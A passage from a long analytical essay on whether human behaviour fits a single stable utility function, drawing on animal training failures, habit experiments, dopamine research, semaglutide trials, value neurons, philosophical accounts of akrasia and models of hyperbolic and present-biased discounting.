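Calling a product supernormal only because it is popular does not explain why it is popular. Claims about what lay outside the ancestral environment are also hard to check. Barrett writes that human instincts developed for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, but by then people lived on every continent except Antarctica and some had started to farm. Yudkowsky says that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment, but honey is about 80% sugar, more than most chocolate bars. His claim is more plausible if he means that no natural food has so much of all three together.

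Experiments can answer part of this objection. A researcher can vary one feature in steps, from low values to beyond the natural maximum, and measure the response each time. Suppose volunteers can eat as much as they like of yoghurts that contain 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% sugar. If they eat more of the 10% yoghurt than of any other, the sweeter ones are not supernormal in sweetness, even if such products sell well. The researcher makes the prediction before seeing the result, and needs only a rough idea of the past, such as how sweet wild fruit and honey are.

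The food trials come close to this design, but neither took a feature past its natural maximum. Hall compared only two levels of energy density, and Forde and colleagues compared only two eating speeds. Even a full set of steps wouldn't show whether the response is innate, because a learned response can also peak beyond the familiar range. Ross-Smith used gull chicks straight from an incubator, but a comparable test isn't possible with children. Still, newborn babies readily accept sweet liquids, so at least a liking for sweetness doesn't have to be learned.

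### Years of life and numbers of children

The food trials measured calories and weight, not fitness, so they can't show that ultra-processed food is an evolutionary trap. If a woman has two children by 35 and obesity causes her to die at 70 instead of 80, she still has two children. Her grandchildren lose some help, which may reduce her fitness a little. The reduction could be greater if obesity made it harder for her to find a partner or conceive. But where most couples stop at two children, a couple who need an extra year to conceive may still have two.

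Contraception is the reverse case, since it lowers fitness with little or no harm to health. A couple who use it to keep their family small achieve their goal, whereas someone who wants to stay slim but eats 500 extra calories a day defeats their own. Harm to health is therefore more relevant than lost fitness to whether people act on a consistent ranking. But Hall's volunteers might have misjudged how much they were eating, and a utility maximiser could make the same mistake. Repeating the trial with people who want to lose weight, and telling them their calorie count after every meal, would test this explanation. It would be ruled out if they still ate more on the ultra-processed diet.

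## Does the brain weigh its drives on a single scale of value?

An animal that is hungry, thirsty and frightened can do only one thing at a time. Its brain may choose by giving each option a value on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a *common currency*, and picking the option with the highest value. Or separate systems may control behaviour, so that a strong cue can determine what the animal does without any comparison of values. Psychologists distinguish habits, innate responses to cues, and planning based on expected outcomes, and they have experiments that separate the three.

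### Pigs that rooted coins

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained more than 6,000 animals for exhibits, television and advertising. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of their failures. They rewarded pigs with food for carrying large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins per reward. At first a pig would run back and forth eagerly. Over the following weeks it began to drop each coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it didn't earn enough food in a day. This happened with pig after pig.

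The Brelands trained a raccoon to put one coin in a metal box, but when it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together. At least a fifth of the chickens they trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor. In nature, raccoons may rub the shells off crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards instinctive behaviour, even when this delays the reward or prevents it.

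When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the rooting got worse. If the pigs had rooted because they enjoyed it more than eating, hunger should have reduced the rooting by making food worth more to them. The result makes sense if hunger strengthens every innate way of getting food, including ones that don't work on a wooden coin. A single scale of value can explain this if hunger also raises the value of rooting, but that only redescribes the tendency as a value.

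The Brelands reported on failed exhibits and had no control groups, and they trained most of their animals successfully. Their examples show that an innate response can override a learned way of getting food, but not how often this happens.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks just like a rat that presses it to get food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test that Adams and Dickinson devised to tell them apart. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, by letting it eat its fill or making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it can't learn anything new from pressing.

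A rat that presses a lever because it expects a pellet should press less once it no longer wants the pellet, and after moderate training rats do. To do this, they must know what the lever produces and judge the pellet by their current needs. This comes close to a preference, although the test doesn't show whether the rat would look for pellets by other means. After long training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this behaviour a *habit*, because the surroundings trigger it regardless of what it produces.

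Although people repeat the same actions for years, their habits have been hard to demonstrate in experiments. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days were more likely than people who had practised for one day to keep pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra practice, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment, and failed every time.

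In another attempt, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students with more practice were no more likely to go on pressing the useless pedal, though they should have been if practice had created a habit.

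That much practice took only about a quarter of an hour, very little compared with years of locking the same front door. But the failures to repeat the 2009 result are harder to dismiss, because De Wit and colleagues had at least 24 people in each group, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

Later experiments have had more success at inducing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had people play a game on their phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to a reward losing its value. Yet the most engaged players, who had practised more and won more, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value, so repetition alone doesn't determine whether a habit forms. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses within about an hour, but the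 researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another. They also hadn't checked whether the task predicts real-life habits.

*Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which people tried to prevent slips by planning either their response to a cue ("if I see stimulus X, I will press Y") or the outcome they would avoid ("I will not press for outcome X"). Planning the response prevented more slips, which is indirect evidence that the cue was causing them. In a separate study, though, plans of this kind didn't break people's smoking habits.

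These results count somewhat against cousin_it's view that a day consists of thousands of tendency-driven decisions. People do act without deliberating, but in most of these experiments they stopped once the action no longer served a purpose. They may also drop many everyday routines once those stop being useful, as the shopper drops the brand when it goes bad.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides reward into *wanting*, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, and *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, and researchers use this reaction to measure liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another, don't seek food and will starve unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues, so they seem to like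 food even though they no longer want it.

On Berridge's account, a cue that predicts a reward takes on some of the reward's pull. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Dalbir Bindra. Frederick Toates added that this pull varies with the state of the body, so the smell of a bakery draws a hungry person more than one who has just had lunch.

Salt provides a useful test because laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food and almost never lack it. Rats learn that a cue, such as a sound, predicts an unpleasantly salty taste, and they come to dislike the cue. Researchers then deplete the rats' sodium. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the cue changes from negative to positive, and the rats approach it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that salt-seeking rises even in rats that have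 never lacked sodium before, and so could not have learned that salt is good in that state.

Habit can't explain this, since it would have kept the rats away from the cue. Ordinary planning doesn't easily explain it either, because every salty taste the rats remembered was unpleasant. The body's state also can't simply have multiplied the cue's learned value, because a negative value such as −5 stays negative when multiplied by any positive number. Selection must have built in a link between lack of sodium and the attraction of salt, and the rats' learning then connected that attraction to the cue.

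Dopamine may not underlie every kind of wanting. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to Berridge's account. This didn't change the animals' appetite for salt, but it did affect how much water they drank. If different drives run partly on different signals, wanting isn't a single quantity that dopamine raises or lowers.

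People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine cells, and many of them take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors. While taking these drugs, some patients with no history of problem gambling begin to gamble compulsively, and they often stop after their doctor reduces the dose. Berridge's theory can explain this as increased wanting without increased liking. But the gambling alone doesn't show that the pleasure of winning stayed the same, and the drugs might also make people learn less from their losses.

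### A drug for one appetite that affects another

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after meals and the brain also produces. Drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, imitate it and reduce appetite. If they also change how much alcohol people drink, then altering a bodily signal can change what people pursue even when they have learned nothing new about alcohol.

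In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025), 48 adults who weren't trying to drink less took low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Before the treatment and near its end, the researchers offered them their favourite drinks in a laboratory. Those on semaglutide drank less, with a standardised effect of −0.48, where 0.5 counts as large. But this result came from only 25 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to −0.85. Semaglutide also reduced weekly craving (−0.39) and the number of drinks people had on days when they drank (−0.41). It didn't reduce the number of days on which they drank, and their average daily consumption didn't clearly fall.

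In the laboratory session, people could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes. If semaglutide had lowered the value of alcohol on a scale it shares with money, they should have waited longer, but the drug had no detectable effect on the delay. Perhaps it makes people feel they have had enough sooner, which would lower the value of the fourth drink but not the first. That would be consistent with a single scale, as would a change in the delay that was too small for the trial to detect.

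*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and longer trial in Copenhagen. All 108 patients were obese, wanted help with their drinking and were offered talking therapy. After 26 weeks of injections, the share of heavy drinking days had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjusting for each group's starting level, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month, a medium effect (0.57 standard deviations). Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with placebo.

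Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group, so many patients could have guessed which injection they were getting. This might have influenced their reports. The placebo group said they had cut their drinking by almost half, yet the average level of an alcohol marker in their blood didn't change. In the semaglutide group the marker fell by about half, which is hard to explain by biased reporting.

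A trial of semaglutide tablets in 50 adults had mixed results. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reported fewer heavy drinking days. But according to AJMC (2026), a medical news site, the drug missed the trial's main target, which was to reduce craving in response to alcohol cues in a laboratory. It also didn't significantly reduce average daily drinking, though self-reported craving fell.

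Together the trials give fairly good evidence that semaglutide reduces heavy drinking, but they don't show how. Alcohol contains calories, so people might drink less for the same reason they eat less. In the Copenhagen trial, people who lost more weight tended to cut their heavy drinking more. In the tablet trial, however, drinking fell without weight loss, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The evidence that the drug weakens the pull of rewards in general is thin. Cigarette use fell among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial, but the drug had no clear effect on smoking among the 31 in Copenhagen.

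A drug that reduced the value of everything by the same proportion wouldn't change anyone's choices, because the ranking would stay the same. Semaglutide must either lower the value of heavy drinking relative to other things or act on drinking without going through a common scale.

Semaglutide is also the closest real equivalent to Alexander's green button, which would remove his urge for cookies. The Copenhagen patients wanted to drink less and accepted weekly injections that might help. Five people in the placebo group left the trial after getting semaglutide on prescription, though some may have wanted it for their weight. Seeking out a drug to weaken an appetite is evidence of a preference, just as shutting the kitchen door is. The people in Hendershot's trial, however, drank less without setting out to.

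A person's choices could fit one utility function before the treatment and another afterwards. The trials don't refute expected utility theory, because it doesn't explain where a person's utilities come from, but they make it harder to treat the function as a fixed feature of the person.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

To look for a common scale, researchers need to measure value separately from brain activity. They can do this by having a monkey choose between different amounts of two juices. If the monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. The researchers can then check whether any neuron's firing follows these values.

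Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such neurons in 2006 in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells found in the monkey experiments. Some cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others to which juice the monkey chooses. The third group responds to the value of the chosen juice, whichever it is, so in the example these cells would fire equally for one drop of grape and three of apple. Their activity is the best evidence for a common currency at the level of single neurons.

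A neuron can track value without influencing the choice, so *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* tested the region's role directly. It found that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between juices without changing the value of either offer. This is better evidence than firing rates alone because the researchers intervened in the process.

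Brain imaging in people covers a wider range of goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which disputes the idea of a common currency, acknowledges that activity in overlapping regions reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one experiment, activity at the back of this area varied with the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in a neighbouring part of the frontal lobe reflects how much people will bid for food in an auction.

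But the scale is not fixed. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that neurons adjust to the range of offers, much as a farmer's satisfaction adapts to richer land.

This adjustment would distort choices if the brain compared raw firing rates. Suppose a monkey values grape and apple juice equally, drop for drop. One neuron tracks offers of up to two drops of grape, another tracks offers of up to ten drops of apple, and each fires 20 times a second for its largest offer. Five drops of apple would then produce only half the firing rate of two drops of grape, and the monkey would choose the smaller drink. But the monkeys' preferences didn't change when the experimenters changed the range of offers, so some later step must correct for the adjustment. Values can therefore be more stable than the firing of the neurons that represent them.

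### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not use a common currency. An animal could learn directly which action to take in which situation, without calculating what each option is worth. Neurons would still appear to track value if they responded to something that varies with it. For example, a bigger drink attracts more attention and more vigorous licking. Experimenters can control for some of these other explanations, but ruling out all of them is difficult.

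Vlaev and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that people might compare options without first giving each a value of its own. Someone choosing between two flats could compare features such as rent, size and location, and take the flat that is better on more of them.

Experiments that disrupt brain regions have also given inconsistent results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, researchers switched off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and their choices did not change. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes conflicting results from other studies that damaged or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex. It also lists three other regions that carry value signals and affect decisions when disrupted.

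Defenders of a common currency can reply that rat and monkey brains differ, and that the inner part of the region isn't where the monkey researchers found their value neurons. They can also say that a choice may survive the loss of one region because other regions can take over its role. These replies are reasonable, but evidence against a single scale is harder to find if the scale could be in many places.

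More basically, the evidence in favour does not establish that very different drives share one scale. Juices are very similar goods, and a monkey that compares grape with apple on one scale might still deal with a snake through a separate system that makes it jump before any comparison takes place. Human imaging includes more varied goods, but each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so two groups of cells that tracked money and faces separately could look like one signal if they lay close together.

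Brains can probably represent different goods on something like a common scale when an animal is choosing between offers in front of it, but the evidence doesn't show that everything people do involves such a choice. The Brelands' pig, for example, was not, as far as anyone can tell, comparing the value of a meal with that of tossing a coin.

### What a common scale would and wouldn't settle

*Representations of Value in the Brain* describes a common scale of value as mathematically necessary for consistent choices. But numbers can describe consistent choices even if the brain doesn't contain those numbers. For example, someone who always takes the cheapest flat, and the larger one if two cost the same, will choose consistently without assigning an overall value to any flat.

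Other methods of comparing options do produce cycles. Suppose someone ranks three flats on three features and always prefers the flat that wins on two of them:

| Flat | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose apartment A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and location, and C beats A on size and location. Someone who picks whichever apartment wins on more of these attributes will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Whether a brain without a common scale chooses consistently therefore depends on how it compares options.

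Finding a common scale wouldn't guarantee consistency either, because the values on it could change from one moment to the next. Some changes are compatible with a single utility function. A person who chooses water when thirsty and bread when hungry can have one, as long as it counts quenching thirst and relieving hunger as outcomes. The dieter's choices are harder to fit. Suppose his brain gives staying slim 4 points, and gives a cookie 5 when it is on the table but only 2 when it is in the cupboard. In the morning, with the cookie in the cupboard, he decides to leave it alone, but in the evening he sees it on the table and eats it. He chooses the option with the highest value on a single scale both times, yet his choice changes even though the cookie and its effect on his weight are the same.

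## Why do people act against their own judgement?

A dieter who decides in the morning not to eat a cookie and eats it in the evening may have changed his mind. His behaviour is harder to explain if he still thinks, while eating, that it would be better not to. Philosophers use the term *akrasia* for acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best.

A person acts akratically when she chooses one option despite judging another to be better overall, taking into account taste, health and everything else she cares about. Someone who orders chocolate mousse instead of bran cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, isn't akratic if she thinks the mousse is better overall.

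### Three principles that conflict

In 1970, the philosopher Donald Davidson stated the puzzle in terms of three principles, which *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* lists together:

- If a person wants to do A more than B, and believes himself free to do either, then he will intentionally do A if he does either of them intentionally.
- If a person judges that it would be better to do A than B, then he wants to do A more than B.
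- People sometimes act akratically.

If the dieter judges that leaving the cookie would be better than eating it, the second principle implies that he wants to leave it more than he wants to eat it. By the first principle, he will then leave it if he intentionally does either. So he can't intentionally eat the cookie while judging that leaving it would be better, but the third principle implies that people do such things.

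Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, refutes the claim that people always maximise a function that represents their judgements. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that people have a utility function, since that function represents their choices. A man who eats every cookie he sees, and disapproves every time, may be choosing consistently. His behaviour would be evidence against the weaker claim only if his choices also changed when nothing he cares about had changed, such as when someone moves the same cookie from the cupboard to the table.

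### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects the third principle. Most people think that a man can know what is best and do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates first gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. On this view, drink and rich food are bad only because they later cause illness or poverty, which are painful. He then replaces "pleasure" with "the good" in the popular explanation, so that a man does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him, which seems absurd. Socrates argues that such a man has accepted a greater evil for a smaller good, which nobody would do after weighing them correctly.

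Plato has Socrates blame distance when people choose a pleasure that brings greater pain later. Things look larger when they are near, and a nearby pleasure can seem greater than the pain that will follow it. An art of measuring pleasures and pains would correct the error, so Socrates concludes that giving in to oneself is nothing but ignorance.

The argument depends on the premise that pleasure is the only good, and Socrates gives his listeners a chance to withdraw it. If a man also values something else, such as keeping his word, it is no longer absurd to say that pleasure overcame his regard for keeping it. The comparison with sight also has a weakness, because a man who knows that a distant tower is taller than the house in front of him isn't deceived, even though the house still looks bigger. Similarly, a dieter may judge the value of a cookie correctly and still feel more drawn to it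 than to being slim next year.

The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare also denied that akrasia happens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains. He held that anyone who judges that he ought to do something thereby accepts a command to himself, and that accepting a command sincerely means obeying it if one can. Someone who seems akratic must therefore be unable to resist, or must mean by "ought" only that other people would think he should. Both happen, but they don't cover every case. J. L. Austin described a man at a college dinner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each guest. The man doesn't snatch them or wolf them down, and Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

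In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepted that people sometimes act against their own judgement, which he called akrasia. He described people whose passion keeps them from acting on reason but doesn't convince them that they should pursue pleasure without limit. He ranked them above the profligate, who do believe this.

Aristotle also held that the akratic person lacks knowledge in some sense. On the interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia* favours, an impetuous person acts before reasoning about what to do, while a weak person reaches the right conclusion and then briefly loses his grasp of it. He may still be able to state it, as a drunk can recite verses. On a rival interpretation, emotion is sometimes simply stronger than reason, and the "ignorance" is only a failure to act. But Aristotle wrote that the akratic person's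 knowledge returns afterwards, and it's hard to see how a failure to act could turn back into knowledge.

Aristotle's view is difficult to test because a dieter may admit, while eating, that he shouldn't be, whether or not he has lost his grasp of that judgement.

### Davidson's solution

Davidson thought all three principles were true and tried to show that they didn't conflict. His solution depends on the difference between judging that A is better *in the light of certain reasons* and judging outright that A is better. The encyclopedia compares this to a detective's reasoning. Hercule Poirot may accept that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard, but want more before concluding that Mustard is guilty.

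On Davidson's account, the akratic dieter judges that, in light of all his reasons, it would be better to leave the cookie, but he doesn't judge outright that leaving it is better. The second principle concerns only outright judgements, so it doesn't imply that he wants to leave the cookie more than he wants to eat it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, Davidson's view implies that he judges outright that eating it is better.

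Davidson considers the dieter irrational, even though the dieter doesn't contradict himself. The dieter breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best given all the available relevant reasons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare it to the principle of believing the hypothesis that the evidence as a whole supports.

Most later philosophers think that Davidson left out the cases that matter most. Michael Bratman gives the example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached an outright judgement against drinking, and Davidson's principles imply that he can't then drink intentionally. Davidson might say that Sam hasn't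 really reached that judgement, but the only evidence for this is that Sam is drinking.

Alfred Mele gives up the second principle instead. He thinks that the strength of a desire can be out of proportion to the value a person places on its object, especially when a reward is close. The separation of wanting from liking suggests one way this could happen. Critics object that a desire so far out of line with a person's judgement might compel him, in which case he isn't acting freely. To tell the difference, Gary Watson suggested that a person normally acts on a desire to satisfy it, as Austin's diner does when he takes the ice cream, whereas someone acting compulsively only wants to be rid of the desire.

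People who act against their judgement aren't always making a mistake, because the judgement may be wrong. In an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Emily has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. One day those feelings lead her to quit on impulse. They are a response to real problems, since the work doesn't suit her talents and the people who do well in the programme are very different from her. Defenders of the traditional view reply that her reasoning is still faulty because she ignores her own conclusion. Both sides can be right, as Arpaly is assessing what Emily did and her opponents are assessing how she came to do it.

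### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton (2003) thinks weakness of will differs from akrasia. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a man who believes he should give up meat. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop but keeps giving in to steak, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but most people wouldn't call him weak-willed.

Holton calls an intention a *resolution* if part of its purpose is to withstand desires that the person expects to have later. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and gives up after one isn't weak-willed, because giving up is reasonable and going on would be mere stubbornness.

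Weakness of will in this sense doesn't require a conflict at the moment of acting. A man might resolve to run on Tuesday, then feel tired that day and decide that running isn't worth it. He isn't akratic, because he has acted on his current judgement. Alison McIntyre argues that he may be worse off than someone who stays on the sofa knowing that he should run, because he has also given himself a convenient excuse for not running.

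Holton first claimed that his definition captured what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, but he later withdrew the claim. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May (2010) surveyed people's judgements about cases and concluded that acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution both make people more likely to use the term, but that neither is enough by itself. Whether the action is morally good or bad also matters.

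Abandoning a plan is different from acting against a judgement one still holds, and the distinction is useful whatever people call the two. A theory that explains why people do the first may not explain how anyone does the second.

### Discounting the future

People usually value a reward less if they have to wait for it, which economists call *discounting*. The psychologist George Ainslie argues that people have a widespread tendency to discount in a way that produces reversals of preference. In the *hyperbolic* formula, the present value V of a reward of size A after a delay D is

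V = A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. Take k = 1 per day, which is unrealistically steep but makes the arithmetic easy, and suppose that a reward of 50 comes five days before a reward of 100.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 |

The person prefers the larger reward until the smaller one is four days away, then prefers the smaller one. The larger reward always comes five days after the smaller one, but those five days matter more as the rewards get closer. When the smaller reward is ten days away, the extra wait raises the divisor from 11 to 16, an increase of less than half. When it is one day away, the same wait raises the divisor from 2 to 7, more than tripling it.

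Socrates' comparison with distance fits this formula well. The apparent height of a building is roughly its real height divided by its distance, so a house can hide a tower twice its height from someone standing close to the house.

With *exponential* discounting, each day of delay multiplies the value by the same number δ, which is less than 1:

V = A × δᴰ

If the smaller reward is d days away, the ratio of its value to that of the larger one is

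(50 × δᵈ) / (100 × δᵈ⁺⁵) = 0.5 / δ⁵

The ratio does not depend on d, so it is the same however close the rewards are. If δ is 0.9, the ratio is 0.85, and the person always prefers to wait. If δ is 0.8, it is 1.53, and she always prefers the smaller reward. However impatient she is, she will never reverse a choice just because time has passed.

Economists often use a simpler model, which David Laibson popularised in 1997. It multiplies the value of everything after the present by a second number, β, which is also less than 1:

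U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good today is, u₁ how good tomorrow is, and so on. If β is 0.4 and δ is 1, the rewards are worth 20 and 40 while both are in the future, so the person plans to wait. When the smaller reward becomes available today, its value rises to 50, more than the 40 she places on the larger one, and she takes it. Economists call this *present bias*.

The same model can explain putting off unpleasant work. Suppose a woman's tax return will take 6 units of effort on Monday or 8 on Tuesday, with β at 0.5 and δ at 1. On Sunday the two amounts of effort feel like 3 and 4, so she plans to do it on Monday. On Monday they feel like 6 and 4, so she leaves it until Tuesday.

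The two formulas predict different choices one day before the smaller reward arrives. If the choice is final, the hyperbolic discounter takes the 50, which she values at 25, over the 100, which she values at 14.3. The present-biased person with β at 0.4 still picks the 100, because neither reward is immediate. A researcher could test these predictions by varying how far ahead people choose. Food or unpleasant work would suit the test better than money, because the date of a payment may have little to do with when someone enjoys it. A person who takes £50 today may not spend it for a month, and one who has to wait for £100 can often borrow.

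In both models, a person's ranking changes as time passes. Her choices can fit one utility function on Sunday and another on Monday, but no single ranking of what happens on which day fits both. She isn't necessarily akratic, though. If her judgement changes along with her ranking, she takes the smaller reward because she now thinks it better. Discounting therefore more easily explains why people break resolutions than why Sam drinks while thinking it best to abstain.

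### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie argues that someone whose preferences reverse can still resist temptation by treating today's choice as evidence about her later choices. If a smoker gives in today, she expects to give in again, so she considers all the later cigarettes when deciding whether to smoke this one. Ainslie calls this *intertemporal bargaining* because she makes something like a deal with her future selves.

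A less extreme k of 0.3 per day illustrates how this could work. At that rate, a reward of 100 in five days is worth 40 to her today, so she prefers 50 now. Suppose she will face the same choice again in ten days and in twenty days, and believes she will choose the same way every time. The three smaller rewards are then worth 50 + 12.5 + 7.1 = 69.6 to her today, and the three larger ones are worth 40 + 18.2 + 11.8 = 70, so she prefers to wait, although her discounting hasn't changed. With k = 1, it would take more than a thousand further choices to outweigh 50 now, so even on this account rules don't protect a sufficiently impatient person from an immediate reward.

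Holton says a smoker would need to believe both that she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette and that she will never quit if she doesn't. He doubts that a reasonable person would hold both beliefs. The first few cigarettes are easy to refuse, but refusing often gets harder as the weeks pass, and many people quit only after several attempts. But the smoker needs only to think that giving in now makes giving in later more likely, by enough to change her choice.

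Holton's main objection is that resisting temptation feels like an effort, but having one desire that is stronger than another doesn't. He thinks people have a separate faculty of willpower, and points out that blood pressure and pulse rise when people act against their inclinations. This shows that resisting can be hard work, but a conflict between two similarly strong desires might raise the pulse too. Resisting also may not have to take effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* reports growing doubts about the theory that willpower gets used up, and describes recent accounts that treat self-control as a skill that need not take effort. Ainslie himself distinguishes keeping a resolution from suppressing an impulse.

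### Two systems or one

In another family of theories, the mind contains one system that plans and one or more that respond to immediate rewards. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten suggests that "I" might be the part that makes long-term plans and then fights lower-level instincts. The winner would depend partly on fixed rules and partly on which side had been better at earning rewards. He isn't sure how true this is, partly because the conscious self can clearly feel the desire to binge on crisps even while the planning part is trying to resist.

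Such a theory can explain Sam's behaviour. His planning system still produces the judgement that he should abstain, but it doesn't control what he does. Davidson later suggested that akrasia makes most sense if parts of the mind operate with some independence. Some people with bulimia describe what triggers a binge as a separate will rather than one of their own desires, according to Stevens, who reviewed a 2024 collection of anthropological essays on akrasia. Their descriptions of how a binge feels are weak evidence about how many systems produce it, because someone with one system and a very strong desire could have the same experience.

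Two-system theories predict that people will give in more often when planning is difficult, for instance when they are distracted or drunk. But these theories can be made to fit either outcome, because a defender can say after any lapse that the impulsive system won and after any success that the planner did. A two-system theory makes a real prediction only if it specifies in advance what strengthens each system.

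The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained temptation in 2001 without dividing the mind or letting preferences change. In their model, a person ranks not just outcomes but also sets of options, or menus. Resisting a tempting option has a cost, even if he succeeds. The value of a menu M is

W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options on the menu. Here u measures how good an option would be without temptation, and v measures how tempting it is.

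For example, suppose going without the cookie has u = 4 and no temptation (v = 0), while eating it has u = 1 and v = 2. A menu without the cookie is worth 4. When the cookie is available, the dieter resists it because 4 + 0 is more than 1 + 2, but the effort of resisting subtracts 2, so the menu is worth only 4 − 2 = 2. If the cookie's v rises to 5, he eats it because 1 + 5 is more than 4 + 0, and the menu is worth 6 − 5 = 1.

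This man would pay to have the cookie removed even if he was certain to resist it, whereas a present-biased person who knew she would resist would have no reason to pay. Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter is also a maximiser with one stable ranking of menus, so avoiding temptation doesn't show that a person has no utility function. But the model doesn't explain why v goes up when the cookie comes out of the cupboard, because the menu hasn't changed if he could reach the cookie just as easily before.

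### A cue without a change of mind

On the tendency view, the sight of a cookie triggers a dieter to reach for it and eat it. This need not change his ranking of outcomes, so he can still judge that he should leave it. In a related view, the philosopher Tamar Schapiro describes weak-willed action as giving up one's role as deliberator and letting an instinctive part of oneself take over, rather than as a mistake in deliberation.

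| Account | What the dieter ranks higher as he gives in | What would help him resist |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting or present bias | The cookie | Choosing further ahead |
| Ainslie's bargaining | The cookie | Seeing today's choice as a precedent |
| Two systems | Leaving it, according to the planner | Anything that strengthens the planner |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | The cookie, because resisting costs too much | A weaker temptation, or none on the menu |
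| Tendency view | Leaving it | Removing the cue |

A 1996 experiment with chimpanzees by Sally Boysen and colleagues separates the effect of a cue from the effect of delay. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two amounts and received the *other* amount, so it did best by pointing to the smaller one. When symbols stood for the amounts, chimpanzees learned to do this. When they saw actual sweets, they kept pointing to the larger pile and getting the smaller one. The wait for the reward was the same in both conditions, so discounting can't explain the difference. Ignorance of the rule is also an unlikely explanation, because the chimpanzees had shown that they could follow it.

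This is close to what the tendency view predicts, and it resembles the behavior of the pigs that rooted coins instead of exchanging them for food. But we can't ask a chimpanzee whether it judged that it should point to the smaller pile. Humans are also better than other apes at this kind of restraint, so it's unclear how often a cue overrides a human plan so completely.

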